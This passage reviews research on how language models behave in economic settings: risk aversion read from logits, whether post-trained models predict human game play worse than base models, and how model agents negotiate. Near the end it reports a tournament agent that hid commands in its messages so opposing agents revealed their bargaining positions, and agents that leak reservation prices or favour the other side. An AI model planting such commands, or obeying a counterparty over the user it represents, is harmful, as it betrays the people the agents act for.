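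Ouyang and colleagues repeated the combined training on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model. From these four models and Mistral, they estimate that a 10% rise in the ethics score reduces risk-taking by 2% to 8%. The calculation uses more than 2,000 answers for each test, but all answers from the same model share the same change in ethics score, so the estimate is based on only five such changes. Mistral had both the largest gain in ethics and one of the largest drops in risk-taking.

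### Reading token scores as utilities

A more exact measurement of risk aversion starts from the scores a model gives its possible answers. Economists often describe human choices with a model that Daniel McFadden developed in the early 1970s. Each option has a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, plus a random amount that differs from one occasion to the next:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

The chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the random term ε follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the chance of choosing each option is given by the same rule that turns logits into token probabilities. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the logit of an answer as its utility and the temperature as the amount of noise.

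Economists have to infer people's utilities from many choices, but a researcher can read an open model's utilities directly from its scores. However, this equivalence between scores and utilities holds for every token a language model produces, including commas, so it doesn't show that the model has preferences in any deeper sense. That depends on whether the scores remain consistent when the options change.

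To get from scores to risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster assume that the logit of an investment rises in proportion to V = μ − βR, the formula introduced earlier. The gap between two answers' logits is then

u_A − u_B = κ[(μ_A − μ_B) − β(R_A − R_B)].

Here κ measures how strongly a difference in value affects the choice, and β measures risk aversion. Regressing the gap on the differences in μ and R gives slopes of κ and −κβ, respectively. Dividing the second slope by the first and changing the sign gives β. For commercial models, the same quantities were estimated from repeated answers.

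### Twelve risk-averse models

Buchanan and Foster built their menus from 170 imaginary portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. They tested seven open models and five commercial ones, and β was positive for all twelve. With returns in percentage points, β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. The earlier example used decimals, which make β 100 times larger.

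The table uses their estimates to show how often four of the models would choose the riskier option in two menus, ignoring any effect of the order. The first menu is the earlier example, a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The second is a choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%.

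| Model | β | κ | Riskier option, first menu | Riskier option, second menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.31 | 86% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.48 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 | 82% | 31% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.10 | 55% | 36% |

Risk aversion in this sense means demanding some extra return for extra risk, and these models often take the risk for the return offered. In the first menu, a chooser prefers the safer option only if β is above 0.0167, so all twelve models would favour the riskier one. In the second menu the threshold is 0.0046, and some models would favour the safer option while others would favour the riskier one.

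Ministral has the highest β but would take the risk in the second menu slightly more often than GPT-4o, because its κ is so low that its choices stay close to an even split. The share of safe choices is therefore an unreliable measure of risk aversion, including in comparisons before and after preference tuning. Tuning that only concentrated probability on the favoured answer would raise κ and leave β unchanged, but the model would choose the safer option more often in some menus and less often in others.

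### How consistent are the preferences?

In some respects the models chose like textbook investors. When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk than the other, every model always gave it more probability. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, were rare. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most, but its rankings were still consistent in 86% of cases.

Irrelevant details nevertheless changed the strength of their preferences. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, the models should have split their probability evenly. GPT-4o instead put more than 99% on one label, on average. This costs nothing when the options are the same, but the effect of position can also decide closer choices. Buchanan and Foster swapped the order of the options and counted how often the seven open models picked the same position both times:

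| Type of menu | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One option is better on both return and risk | 0% |
| Higher return comes with higher risk | 14% |
| Two options of equal estimated value | 42% |

Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others should not change a model's odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster score models on this from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4o scored 0.30. For a single pair of portfolios, a score of 0.30 means the third portfolio changed the odds by a factor of nearly six.

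Rewording the question could matter even more. Llama 3.1 8B had a β of 0.0091 with the standard prompt, 0.0058 with a neutral rewording and only 0.00015, almost risk-neutral, when the same numbers appeared in a compact list. Ministral fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with either alternative, so it was no longer the most risk-averse model. Most of the others changed much less, and Gemma 4 31B stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. The finding that all the models avoid risk is therefore more reliable than any ranking of them by risk aversion.

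When four small open models explained their reasoning first, β fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and rose in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B, so the direction of the change wasn't consistent here either. Reasoning also strengthened the effect of position in all four, most of all in Llama.

### The missing base models

All twelve models had been through post-training. Buchanan and Foster sometimes call Llama 3.1 8B the "base" model, but they mean the chat version before they fine-tuned it to a chosen level of risk aversion. Their results therefore can't show whether the models' caution came from pretraining, SFT or preference tuning. Pretraining is a plausible source, because many writers on investment explain that higher risk should earn a higher return.

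Their method would suit the missing comparison between base and post-trained models. Meta and Alibaba publish base versions of the Llama and Qwen models, so a researcher could read the logits of both versions on the same menus. Estimating β and κ separately would show whether post-training changes the attitude to risk or only how firmly the model acts on it. The researcher would need to test several wordings, because Llama's β moved so far when only the prompt changed.

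The closest test is the Olmo 3 comparison in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which found no systematic change. The comparison is better evidence about preference tuning than the Mistral experiment because it covers successive stages of a full training recipe. But it can't show what human raters reward, so their preferences could still have a different effect. Studies that ask base and post-trained models to predict people's choices between lotteries don't answer the question either, because a model can predict a cautious choice without making one.

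## Do preference-tuned models still predict how people play?

In repeated games, post-trained models usually predict people's choices less accurately than their base models do. In one-shot games and choices between lotteries, the post-trained models usually do better. Shapira and colleagues found both patterns when they compared 120 pairs of open models.

Predicting how people play a game is a different task from playing it. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, 45% of people cooperated in the first round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A good predictor would give cooperation a probability of 45%, whatever move it would make itself. GPT-4 cooperated 92% of the time as a player, but that doesn't show what it would have predicted about people. A model that always played the Nash equilibrium would defect every time, so its moves would be a poor forecast for that group.

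### Chat models as substitutes for people

Economists often reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues given goals rationally. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, propose a counterpart, *Homo silicus*. A researcher gives a language model some money, information and preferences, puts it in a situation and observes what it does. They expect this to be informative because developers design the models to respond as a person would, and because the training text is full of people discussing prices, wages and bargains. That text also includes much of published social science, so a model may simply repeat a famous result.

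In one test, Horton and colleagues reused a 1986 survey question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars after a storm. About 82% of the original respondents called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 six political identities and four price increases, and collected 100 answers for each combination. GPT-4 always called the original increase unfair under left-leaning identities, but its answers were more tolerant under conservative and libertarian ones. All 100 answers were the same in about half of the 24 combinations, though a hundred real socialists or libertarians would probably disagree more with each other.

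Horton and colleagues recommend such simulations mainly for piloting experiments cheaply, and they want researchers to confirm the results with people. Most of this research uses chat models, so it matters whether post-training has made them better or worse substitutes for human participants.

### How the 120 pairs were compared

Shapira and colleagues pair base models with post-trained models from the same developer. They call the post-trained models "aligned", which usually means supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning. The main test covers 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game.

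| Game | Human decisions | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | Whether to accept a split of money that loses value each round |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | Whether to buy from a seller who profits from every sale and may lie about quality |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | Whether to accept a price, reject it or trade elsewhere for no gain |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | Which move to make in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Battle of the Sexes |

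The matrix games come from Akata and colleagues' experiment with 195 people. For contrast, Shapira and colleagues added 2,416 one-shot games with about 93,000 human decisions, and 1,001 choices between two lotteries.

The researchers give a model the rules and the record of play so far, then correlate the probabilities it assigns to the permitted answers with what people did. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, 0 would mean no relationship, and a negative value would mean that the model tends to assign higher probabilities to acceptance where people refuse. The model with the higher correlation counts as the better predictor.

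| Choices to predict | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All multi-round games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Post-trained models won most comparisons in all 12 types of one-shot game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same reversal appears within the longer games when the first round is separated from the rest.

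| Game | Round 1 (base–post-trained) | Later rounds (base–post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32–61 | 82–4 |
| Negotiation | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Persuasion | 23–30 | 31–8 |

Post-trained models have a clear first-round advantage only in bargaining. Their margins in the other two games are so narrow that chance could easily produce them. But the change after round 1 is striking in all three games, which suggests that the base models' advantage depends on having a record of earlier play.

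### Did the test favour base models?

Shapira and colleagues checked whether the difference came from the prompt format. The base model still won 83% of comparisons when both models received plain text, and 84% when both received chat prompts with special markers that the base model had never been trained on. Both figures are below the 91% in the main test, so format explains at most a small part of the gap.

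The prompt's wording didn't explain the base models' advantage either. The standard prompt gives the model the role of the player, which might lead a chat model to answer with the move it would recommend. When the prompt instead asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, base models won 105 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation and lost 3. Across ten wordings in those two games, they won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

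The filters matter more. Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs that gave too little probability to the permitted answers, as described earlier, and pairs in which neither model reached a correlation of 0.3. These two rules removed about half of the 480 possible comparisons. Without them, base models won 380 of the 480, or 79%. The result for persuasion is the least secure, because with some looser filter settings base models led by only 40 to 28, which could be chance.

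The comparisons also overlap, since every pair is tested on the same human decisions, some pairs share a base model, and Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons. The study calculates its very small p-values as if the comparisons were independent, so they overstate the certainty. But the pattern extends beyond Qwen, with base models winning 17–0 among Llama models and 28–2 among Gemma models. The margins were much narrower for DeepSeek (8–4) and SmolLM (5–3).

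All the people in the multi-round games played against language models or against moves taken from GPT-4, so a model produced half of the history they were responding to. Nobody told them this in the first three games, but in the matrix games they knew they might be playing against a model. Researchers still need to test whether base models have the same advantage when both players are human.

### How different are the predictions?

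Counting wins gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the matrix games, which accounted for the most wins, the median gap grew only from 0.04 to 0.11.

The change in bargaining can be large. The correlation with people's decisions was 0.45 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and −0.03 for its post-trained version. For the 70-billion-parameter pair, it fell from 0.39 to −0.27.

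To help interpret these numbers, suppose there are four equally common kinds of offer, which people accept 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these rates has a correlation of only 0.45 with the individual decisions, because the rates don't determine which people will accept. If post-training makes the model overconfident, so that it predicts 0% for the first two kinds of offer and 100% for the others, the correlation drops only to 0.40. If post-training instead multiplies the predicted odds of acceptance by 100 for every offer, the correlation is 0.42.

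Overconfidence or a general bias toward acceptance would therefore lower a model's score on this measure very little. A model scores zero or below only if it ranks the situations differently from people, predicting more acceptance where people accept less.

### Have the models learned norms instead of behaviour?

Shapira and colleagues attribute this pattern to the normative bias discussed earlier, which they connect with preference collapse. Tuning favours answers that raters approve of, but people who play several rounds also bluff and retaliate. In one-shot games, people's choices are closer to what theory predicts, so a model that has learned the theory can predict them well.

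As evidence, they report that post-trained models' predictions in one-shot games had an average correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. Predicting people better could also raise this correlation. Predictions got worse in only some kinds of test, which counts against general damage from post-training, since that would have made them worse in every kind.

Another result fits less well with the idea that tuned models only err by expecting people to behave too decently. Shapira and colleagues told the models that the player was selfish and wanted to maximise personal gain, which should help if that were the only error. Base models still won 100 comparisons and lost 6.

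A simpler explanation is that base models are better at continuing a pattern. In the persuasion and matrix games, the record includes the person's own earlier choices, which are often a good guide to the next one. In bargaining, an acceptance ends the game, so everyone still playing has only rejected offers. A base model that predicted another rejection would be right whenever the most stubborn players remained. This would explain why its advantage begins in round 2 without appealing to norms.

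Removing the dialogue history from the prompt would help test this. Shapira and colleagues tried it, but at most five pairs then gave enough probability to the permitted answers.

How much people disagree may also matter. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other single decisions. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training improved predictions where people mostly agreed, by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale, but made them worse where people were most divided. The benefit vanished at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a two-option question. Post-training may therefore help with some one-shot games because most people choose the same move, whether or not that move is the equilibrium.

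### Asking for percentages instead

Token probabilities may also understate how well post-trained models can predict people. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 trials, but gave the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply.

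The difference carried over to a public opinion survey. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions as 100 different people. On average, 46% of these answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. The figure fell to 22% when they asked GPT-4o to estimate the distribution directly.

Hu and colleagues had post-trained models state a percentage for each option, but read the base models' predictions from their token probabilities. Post-trained models with more than 10 billion parameters usually beat their base versions, though not in every family. The chat model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with 40.8 out of 100, where 0 is the score for treating every option as equally likely. The best base model scored 15.9.

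These results limit what Shapira and colleagues' findings imply for chat models in general. Their 120 pairs include no closed models, and they never asked a post-trained model for percentages. But *SimBench* contains only single decisions, and post-trained models also did well on those in Shapira and colleagues' tests. Nobody seems to have checked whether asking for percentages would close the gap in a game with several rounds.

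### Psych-201

A much larger collection of human choices gives a less dramatic result. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and all their choices. The experiments range from word recognition and memory to public goods games.

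Binz and colleagues measured fit with the negative log-likelihood, which is −log p for a choice to which the model gave probability p. Lower is better, and confident mistakes increase it sharply. If 60% of people cooperate, a model that predicts 60% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that predicts 99% averages 1.85.

In tests of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, the base model fitted people's behaviour better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values), was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

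These effects are small. If the losses were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen response from the post-trained model had a higher loss than one from the base model about 53% of the time. But noise in human choices increases the spread of the losses, which makes d smaller. The consistency of the gap across models is better evidence than its size.

The gap also widened with each Qwen generation, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, although the base models kept improving. Qwen's developers changed many other things between generations, so the trend can't show which part of post-training was responsible.

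Since the measure penalizes overconfidence, the loss of variety described earlier could have caused the whole gap. Binz and colleagues tested this by counting how often each model's most probable answer was the one the person gave. In the example above, both models predict that a person will cooperate, so both are right 60% of the time. If post-training had only made the models more certain, their accuracy would have stayed the same. Accuracy fell, so post-training also changed which answers the models gave the highest probability. Shapira and colleagues' near-zero correlations in bargaining point to the same conclusion.

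The two studies are not fully independent, because Psych-201 includes both Akata and colleagues' repeated games and the one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used. They also seem to disagree, since Binz and colleagues found that post-training worsened the fit in every domain, including economic games. One possible reason is that the log-likelihood penalises overconfidence much more than correlation does. Another is that Psych-201 includes the earlier choices of people who played a series of one-shot games, which a base model can use.

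The fit worsened most in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, which includes tasks like deciding whether a string of letters is a word. Raters' views of fairness are unlikely to explain the decline in these areas. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that post-training makes them less accurate as such models.

They also tested describing the person in the prompt, a common way to make simulated people more realistic. Adding details such as age, gender, nationality and education hardly changed the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Descriptions like Horton and colleagues' political identities may still shift a group's average answer, but this result gives little reason to expect them to help predict individuals.

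### SFT or preference tuning?

Both studies compare base models with finished ones, so neither separates the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT. One pair tested by Shapira and colleagues was Mistral 7B v0.3 and its instruction-tuned version, which the developer describes as the product of SFT without RLHF, according to Jang and colleagues. In the bargaining game, the correlation with human decisions was 0.43 for the base model and 0.09 for the tuned one. If the developer's description is complete, this correlation can fall sharply without RLHF.

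Jang and colleagues also followed OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, through its training. They asked each checkpoint to produce answers with stated frequencies, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured what share of its answers would have to change to match those frequencies.

| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base | 24% |
| After SFT | 32% |
| After DPO | 41% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 44% |

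SFT and DPO each added about nine percentage points. The task measures whether a model can vary its answers as instructed, not whether it can predict people, so the stages might contribute differently in a game. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* studied the risky choices of Olmo 3 models, and the first SFT stage seemed the most likely source of the difference between the chat and reasoning versions.

The image-processing models in Psych-201 also fitted human behaviour slightly worse than their base models did, though their extra training had a different purpose from RLHF. This is a further reason not to attribute the worse fit to RLHF alone.

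### Training a model on what people chose

SFT doesn't have to make predictions worse. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people and is a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained added ones equal to 0.15% of the total. They computed the loss only on the tokens that recorded a person's choice. The method is therefore imitation, as in the first step of InstructGPT's training, but the examples show what people did instead of what a good assistant should write.

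On people whose data had been held back, the resulting model, Centaur, had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. These figures correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 56% for the choice the person made. Centaur also beat specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. *Nature* published a later version of the study as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

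In the 2026 study, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments from Psych-201 that were not in its training data. It fitted people's behaviour better than the original Llama, with an average effect of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. This improvement is larger than the typical loss from ordinary post-training. However, Centaur was trained from a base model, so the result doesn't show that the same training would reverse that loss in a chat model.

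Other tests of this approach are less favourable. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101. All 14 beat the best untuned base model on new participants in familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 unfamiliar experiments. On *SimBench*, Centaur scored 8.5, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model scored 16.6.

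Critics have also argued that Centaur may mostly continue patterns in a person's earlier choices, much as base models might in Shapira and colleagues' games. Oh and Gobet tested this in their own models by replacing the details of each task and its outcomes with generic text while keeping the choices. The models lost 76% of their gain from training, so earlier choices can't account for most of that gain.

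A model that predicts people well may still not play like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind (2025)* tested Centaur as a simulated participant in experiments. In a task where the better option changes partway through, Centaur sometimes never switched. It also struggled to reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left to make, although the original Centaur study had reported human-like exploration in the same task.

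One likely reason is that a predictor works from a real person's earlier choices at every step, while a simulated player works only from its own, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The same problem would arise in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where one unusual defection can change the rest of the game.

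## Are models trained to be helpful weak negotiators?

A model that bargains badly for a user can lose the user's money, not just points in an experimental game. Walmart already uses language models to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu (2026) in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. The models made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without checking any of them with the employees.

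Chat models sometimes give away nearly everything at stake in a negotiation. It is unclear whether RLHF causes this, because searches have found no study that compares a base model with its post-trained version as negotiators. A model rewarded for pleasing people might also try to please the other side, but the same model can be a weak seller and a tough buyer.

### A house with a $10,000 bargaining range

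Suppose a seller will accept no less than $225,000 for a house and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000. These limits are their reservation prices, and the prices between them form the bargaining range. The surplus is the total gain from making a deal, here $10,000, and the price determines how the buyer and seller split it. At a price of p, the buyer gains 235,000 − p and the seller gains p − 225,000, so a price of $230,000 gives each of them $5,000.

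Neither side knows the other's limit, so the first figure either side names can pull the final price toward it. Negotiation researchers call this first figure an anchor.

When a deal has several terms, the parties can increase the surplus. If moving in early is worth $2,000 to the buyer and costs the seller $500, including it in the deal increases the surplus by $1,500. A negotiator who is good at creating surplus can still be bad at claiming a share of it.

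*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used this house sale to compare people with four small OpenAI models. Both sides also knew the asking price was $240,000. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times in ordinary language. The last column is calculated from the median price.

| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
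| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 0% |

The sellers did badly, but the buyers, which were copies of the same models, did very well. If a model tended to give way in either role, the two copies' concessions would roughly cancel out in the price. A price that favours the buyer means that the model plays the two roles differently.

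Many of the sellers revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions, and a buyer who knows the seller's limit has no reason to offer more. Friendly conversation doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because every model's median price stayed within $500 of the figure in the table when Shah and colleagues allowed only numerical offers.

The background information in the prompt mattered much more. Six further versions of the sale varied the time pressure on each side and the quality of its alternatives. GPT-4.1 mini's median price was between $230,000 and $233,800 when the prompt described the house and its neighbourhood, and $225,000 in all six versions without that description. A few lines about the property therefore moved at least half of the surplus from the buyer to the seller, while changes in bargaining power, which should have affected the price, had little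 consistent effect.

### Offering more than they ask for

The best evidence of generous bargaining comes from a trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. The players take turns proposing swaps, three each. In the study, 216 people played and earned money according to how much their chips rose in value. Groups of GPT-4o agents and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents then played from the same starting positions.

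With three colours, the GPT-4o groups achieved 62% of the largest possible total gain and the human groups 59%. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models often offered more, in extreme cases five chips for one. Some of the models' proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the model usually accepted these offers.

The similar scores are weak evidence of how well GPT-4o would protect a user's interests, because they measure the whole group's gain. Suppose a player gives five green chips for one red chip. Green chips are worth the same to everyone, so the group gains only the difference between the two players' values for the red chip. The group would gain the same amount if the player gave one green chip instead of five. Qian and colleagues never mixed people and models in a group, so the experiment doesn't show how much a human partner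 could have taken from GPT-4o.

A simple program did better than either. It estimated the other players' values and proposed the swap with the best expected gain for itself. Players often rejected its proposals, but its groups still reached between 74% and 80% of the possible gain. GPT-4o's early swaps often used up chips it needed for better swaps later, which looks more like poor planning than kindness.

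Newer models can also make very poor deals. In May 2026, Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers. The seller, always Gemini 3 Flash, opened every negotiation with a price above the buyer's limit. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but all four buyers kept almost none of the surplus. Telling them to advocate for the user helped only a little. GPT-5.4 improved the most, by 12% of the surplus.

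Microsoft also compared each buyer's steps with those of a program that gathers information, opens with a favourable offer and concedes slowly. GPT-4.1 took poor steps and got a poor result in 95% of the tasks. The three newer models usually took sensible steps but still got a poor price in about 90% of the tasks.

In one of those pairings, Gemini 3 Flash played both sides, though with somewhat more reasoning as the buyer. It claimed nearly all the surplus as the seller and almost none as the buyer, the reverse of the house sale. A general weakness at bargaining can't explain both results.

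### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities should be able to give up things it cares little about in exchange for things it cares a lot about. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiating a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The researchers gave neither side, one side or both a ranked list of what the other wanted, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. They scored each result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal).

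| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so there is weaker evidence that the information hurt the seller than that it didn't help.

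The agents understood the list and, in their written reasoning, identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers used this information to accommodate buyers, while buyers used it to withhold what sellers wanted. When the two sides preferred different options, such as different car models or warranties, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost nothing in return, since the average final price was within $1,000 of the average in deals where the buyer gave way.

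The first price either side named predicted the final price well, but the importance each side attached to price made little difference. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name a concession and a demand in return before every offer. When both sides were informed, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. It was evidently easier for the model to state a sensible trade in one message than to carry out a plan over several.

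### Who creates the surplus, and who gets it?

Liang and Xu separate the two skills in 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knows how strong demand will be. Each round of delay makes a deal worth less.

More capable models created more value. Excluding the cost of delay, the companies' best models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus and their weakest achieved 91.0%. In 19.2% of negotiations, the weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side, which the best models never did.

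Capability was a worse predictor of who received the surplus. When models played copies of themselves, buyers received an average of 40% of it with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's best model was a capable negotiator by the first measure, but it kept only 27% as a seller against the other companies' best models. All these models had been through post-training, so post-training in general can't explain these differences.

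The prompt had a larger effect than the choice of model. It gave each side a discount factor, δ, which is the value of a deal in the next round as a fraction of the same deal now. Economic theory predicts that this should matter. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players with full information take turns to propose how to divide a sum. The second player accepts an offer only if it is worth at least as much as waiting to make the next proposal. If the first player gets x when proposing and the second gets y when proposing, then

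1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x, which gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

With discount factors of δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, the first player gets 71%. Swapping the two values reduces that to 36%. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the stated discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain. A user could therefore change the result by telling an agent that delay reduces its payoff less than it really does, although the discount factor that worked best depended on the model and its role.

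In Anthropic's marketplace, by contrast, the more capable model got better prices. The company ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For items that sold more than once, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker negotiator didn't seem to notice.

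Some employees had asked for aggressive bargaining, but this made no significant difference once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. An instruction to "negotiate hard" may change little besides the agent's tone, whereas changing the discount factor changes how much the agent can gain by waiting.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters as buyers and found that larger models did not necessarily get better deals.

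### When warmth pays

A friendly negotiator isn't necessarily weak. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer, about 120,000 negotiations in total. GPT-4.5 then rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

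Warm agents reached agreement more often, but when they did, they claimed less than other agents. Dominant agents claimed more. In negotiations with several terms, the extra agreements more than made up for the smaller share, so warm agents earned more overall. For example, a hypothetical agent that closes 80% of its negotiations and earns 50 points from each deal averages 40 points per negotiation, while one that closes 60% and earns 60 points from each deal averages 36.

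The people who wrote the agents' instructions chose how warm to make the agents, so warm agents may also have had better instructions in other ways. But all the agents used the same model, and some bargained hard. The agent with the best combined result prepared a detailed plan before negotiating. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of its competitors, while leaving its opponents unusually satisfied.

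Firm bargaining also works better in some settings. Among the five leading models in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), aggressive opening offers followed by measured concessions outperformed a more accommodating approach.

### Does RLHF cause the concessions?

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest sycophancy as a possible cause of weak negotiation. They argue that a model trained to be agreeable may concede too early or accept the other side's framing, but acknowledge that their experiments don't test this.

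In the main task, two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the second values them the other way round. If each takes all of the good it prefers, their combined value is 400. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. When the agents negotiated freely and reached a deal, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75% of the maximum and Llama 4 Scout averaged 76%.

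These scores fit either an even split or total surrender, since an agent that received everything would have 200 from A and 100 from B, again 300 in total. An even split isn't much of a concession, because both agents give up the same amount. Giving the agents a fixed format for offers raised Llama 4 Scout's average to 84%, which suggests that part of the problem was organising the negotiation.

Sycophancy favours the user, though, not the user's opponent in a negotiation. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a conflict between loyalty to the person an agent represents and helpfulness to the person it is talking to. Software can blur the difference between the two people. Albayaydh and Zhao's sample code, for example, puts the opponent's messages in the position normally reserved for the user's. A model that has learned to satisfy whoever writes there might treat its opponent as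 the person to help.

The tournament provides some evidence that agents obey instructions from the wrong party. The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages, which made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. Those agents lost by following instructions rather than by being generous, and SFT could produce this weakness as easily as RLHF.

Giving an agent a user to talk to can make it bargain harder. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models through seven negotiation games, with the same model on both sides. In one condition, each agent had only a written description of its user's preferences. In another, one agent could consult a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra. That agent earned 13.7% more on average, opened with somewhat more ambitious offers and conceded in smaller steps.

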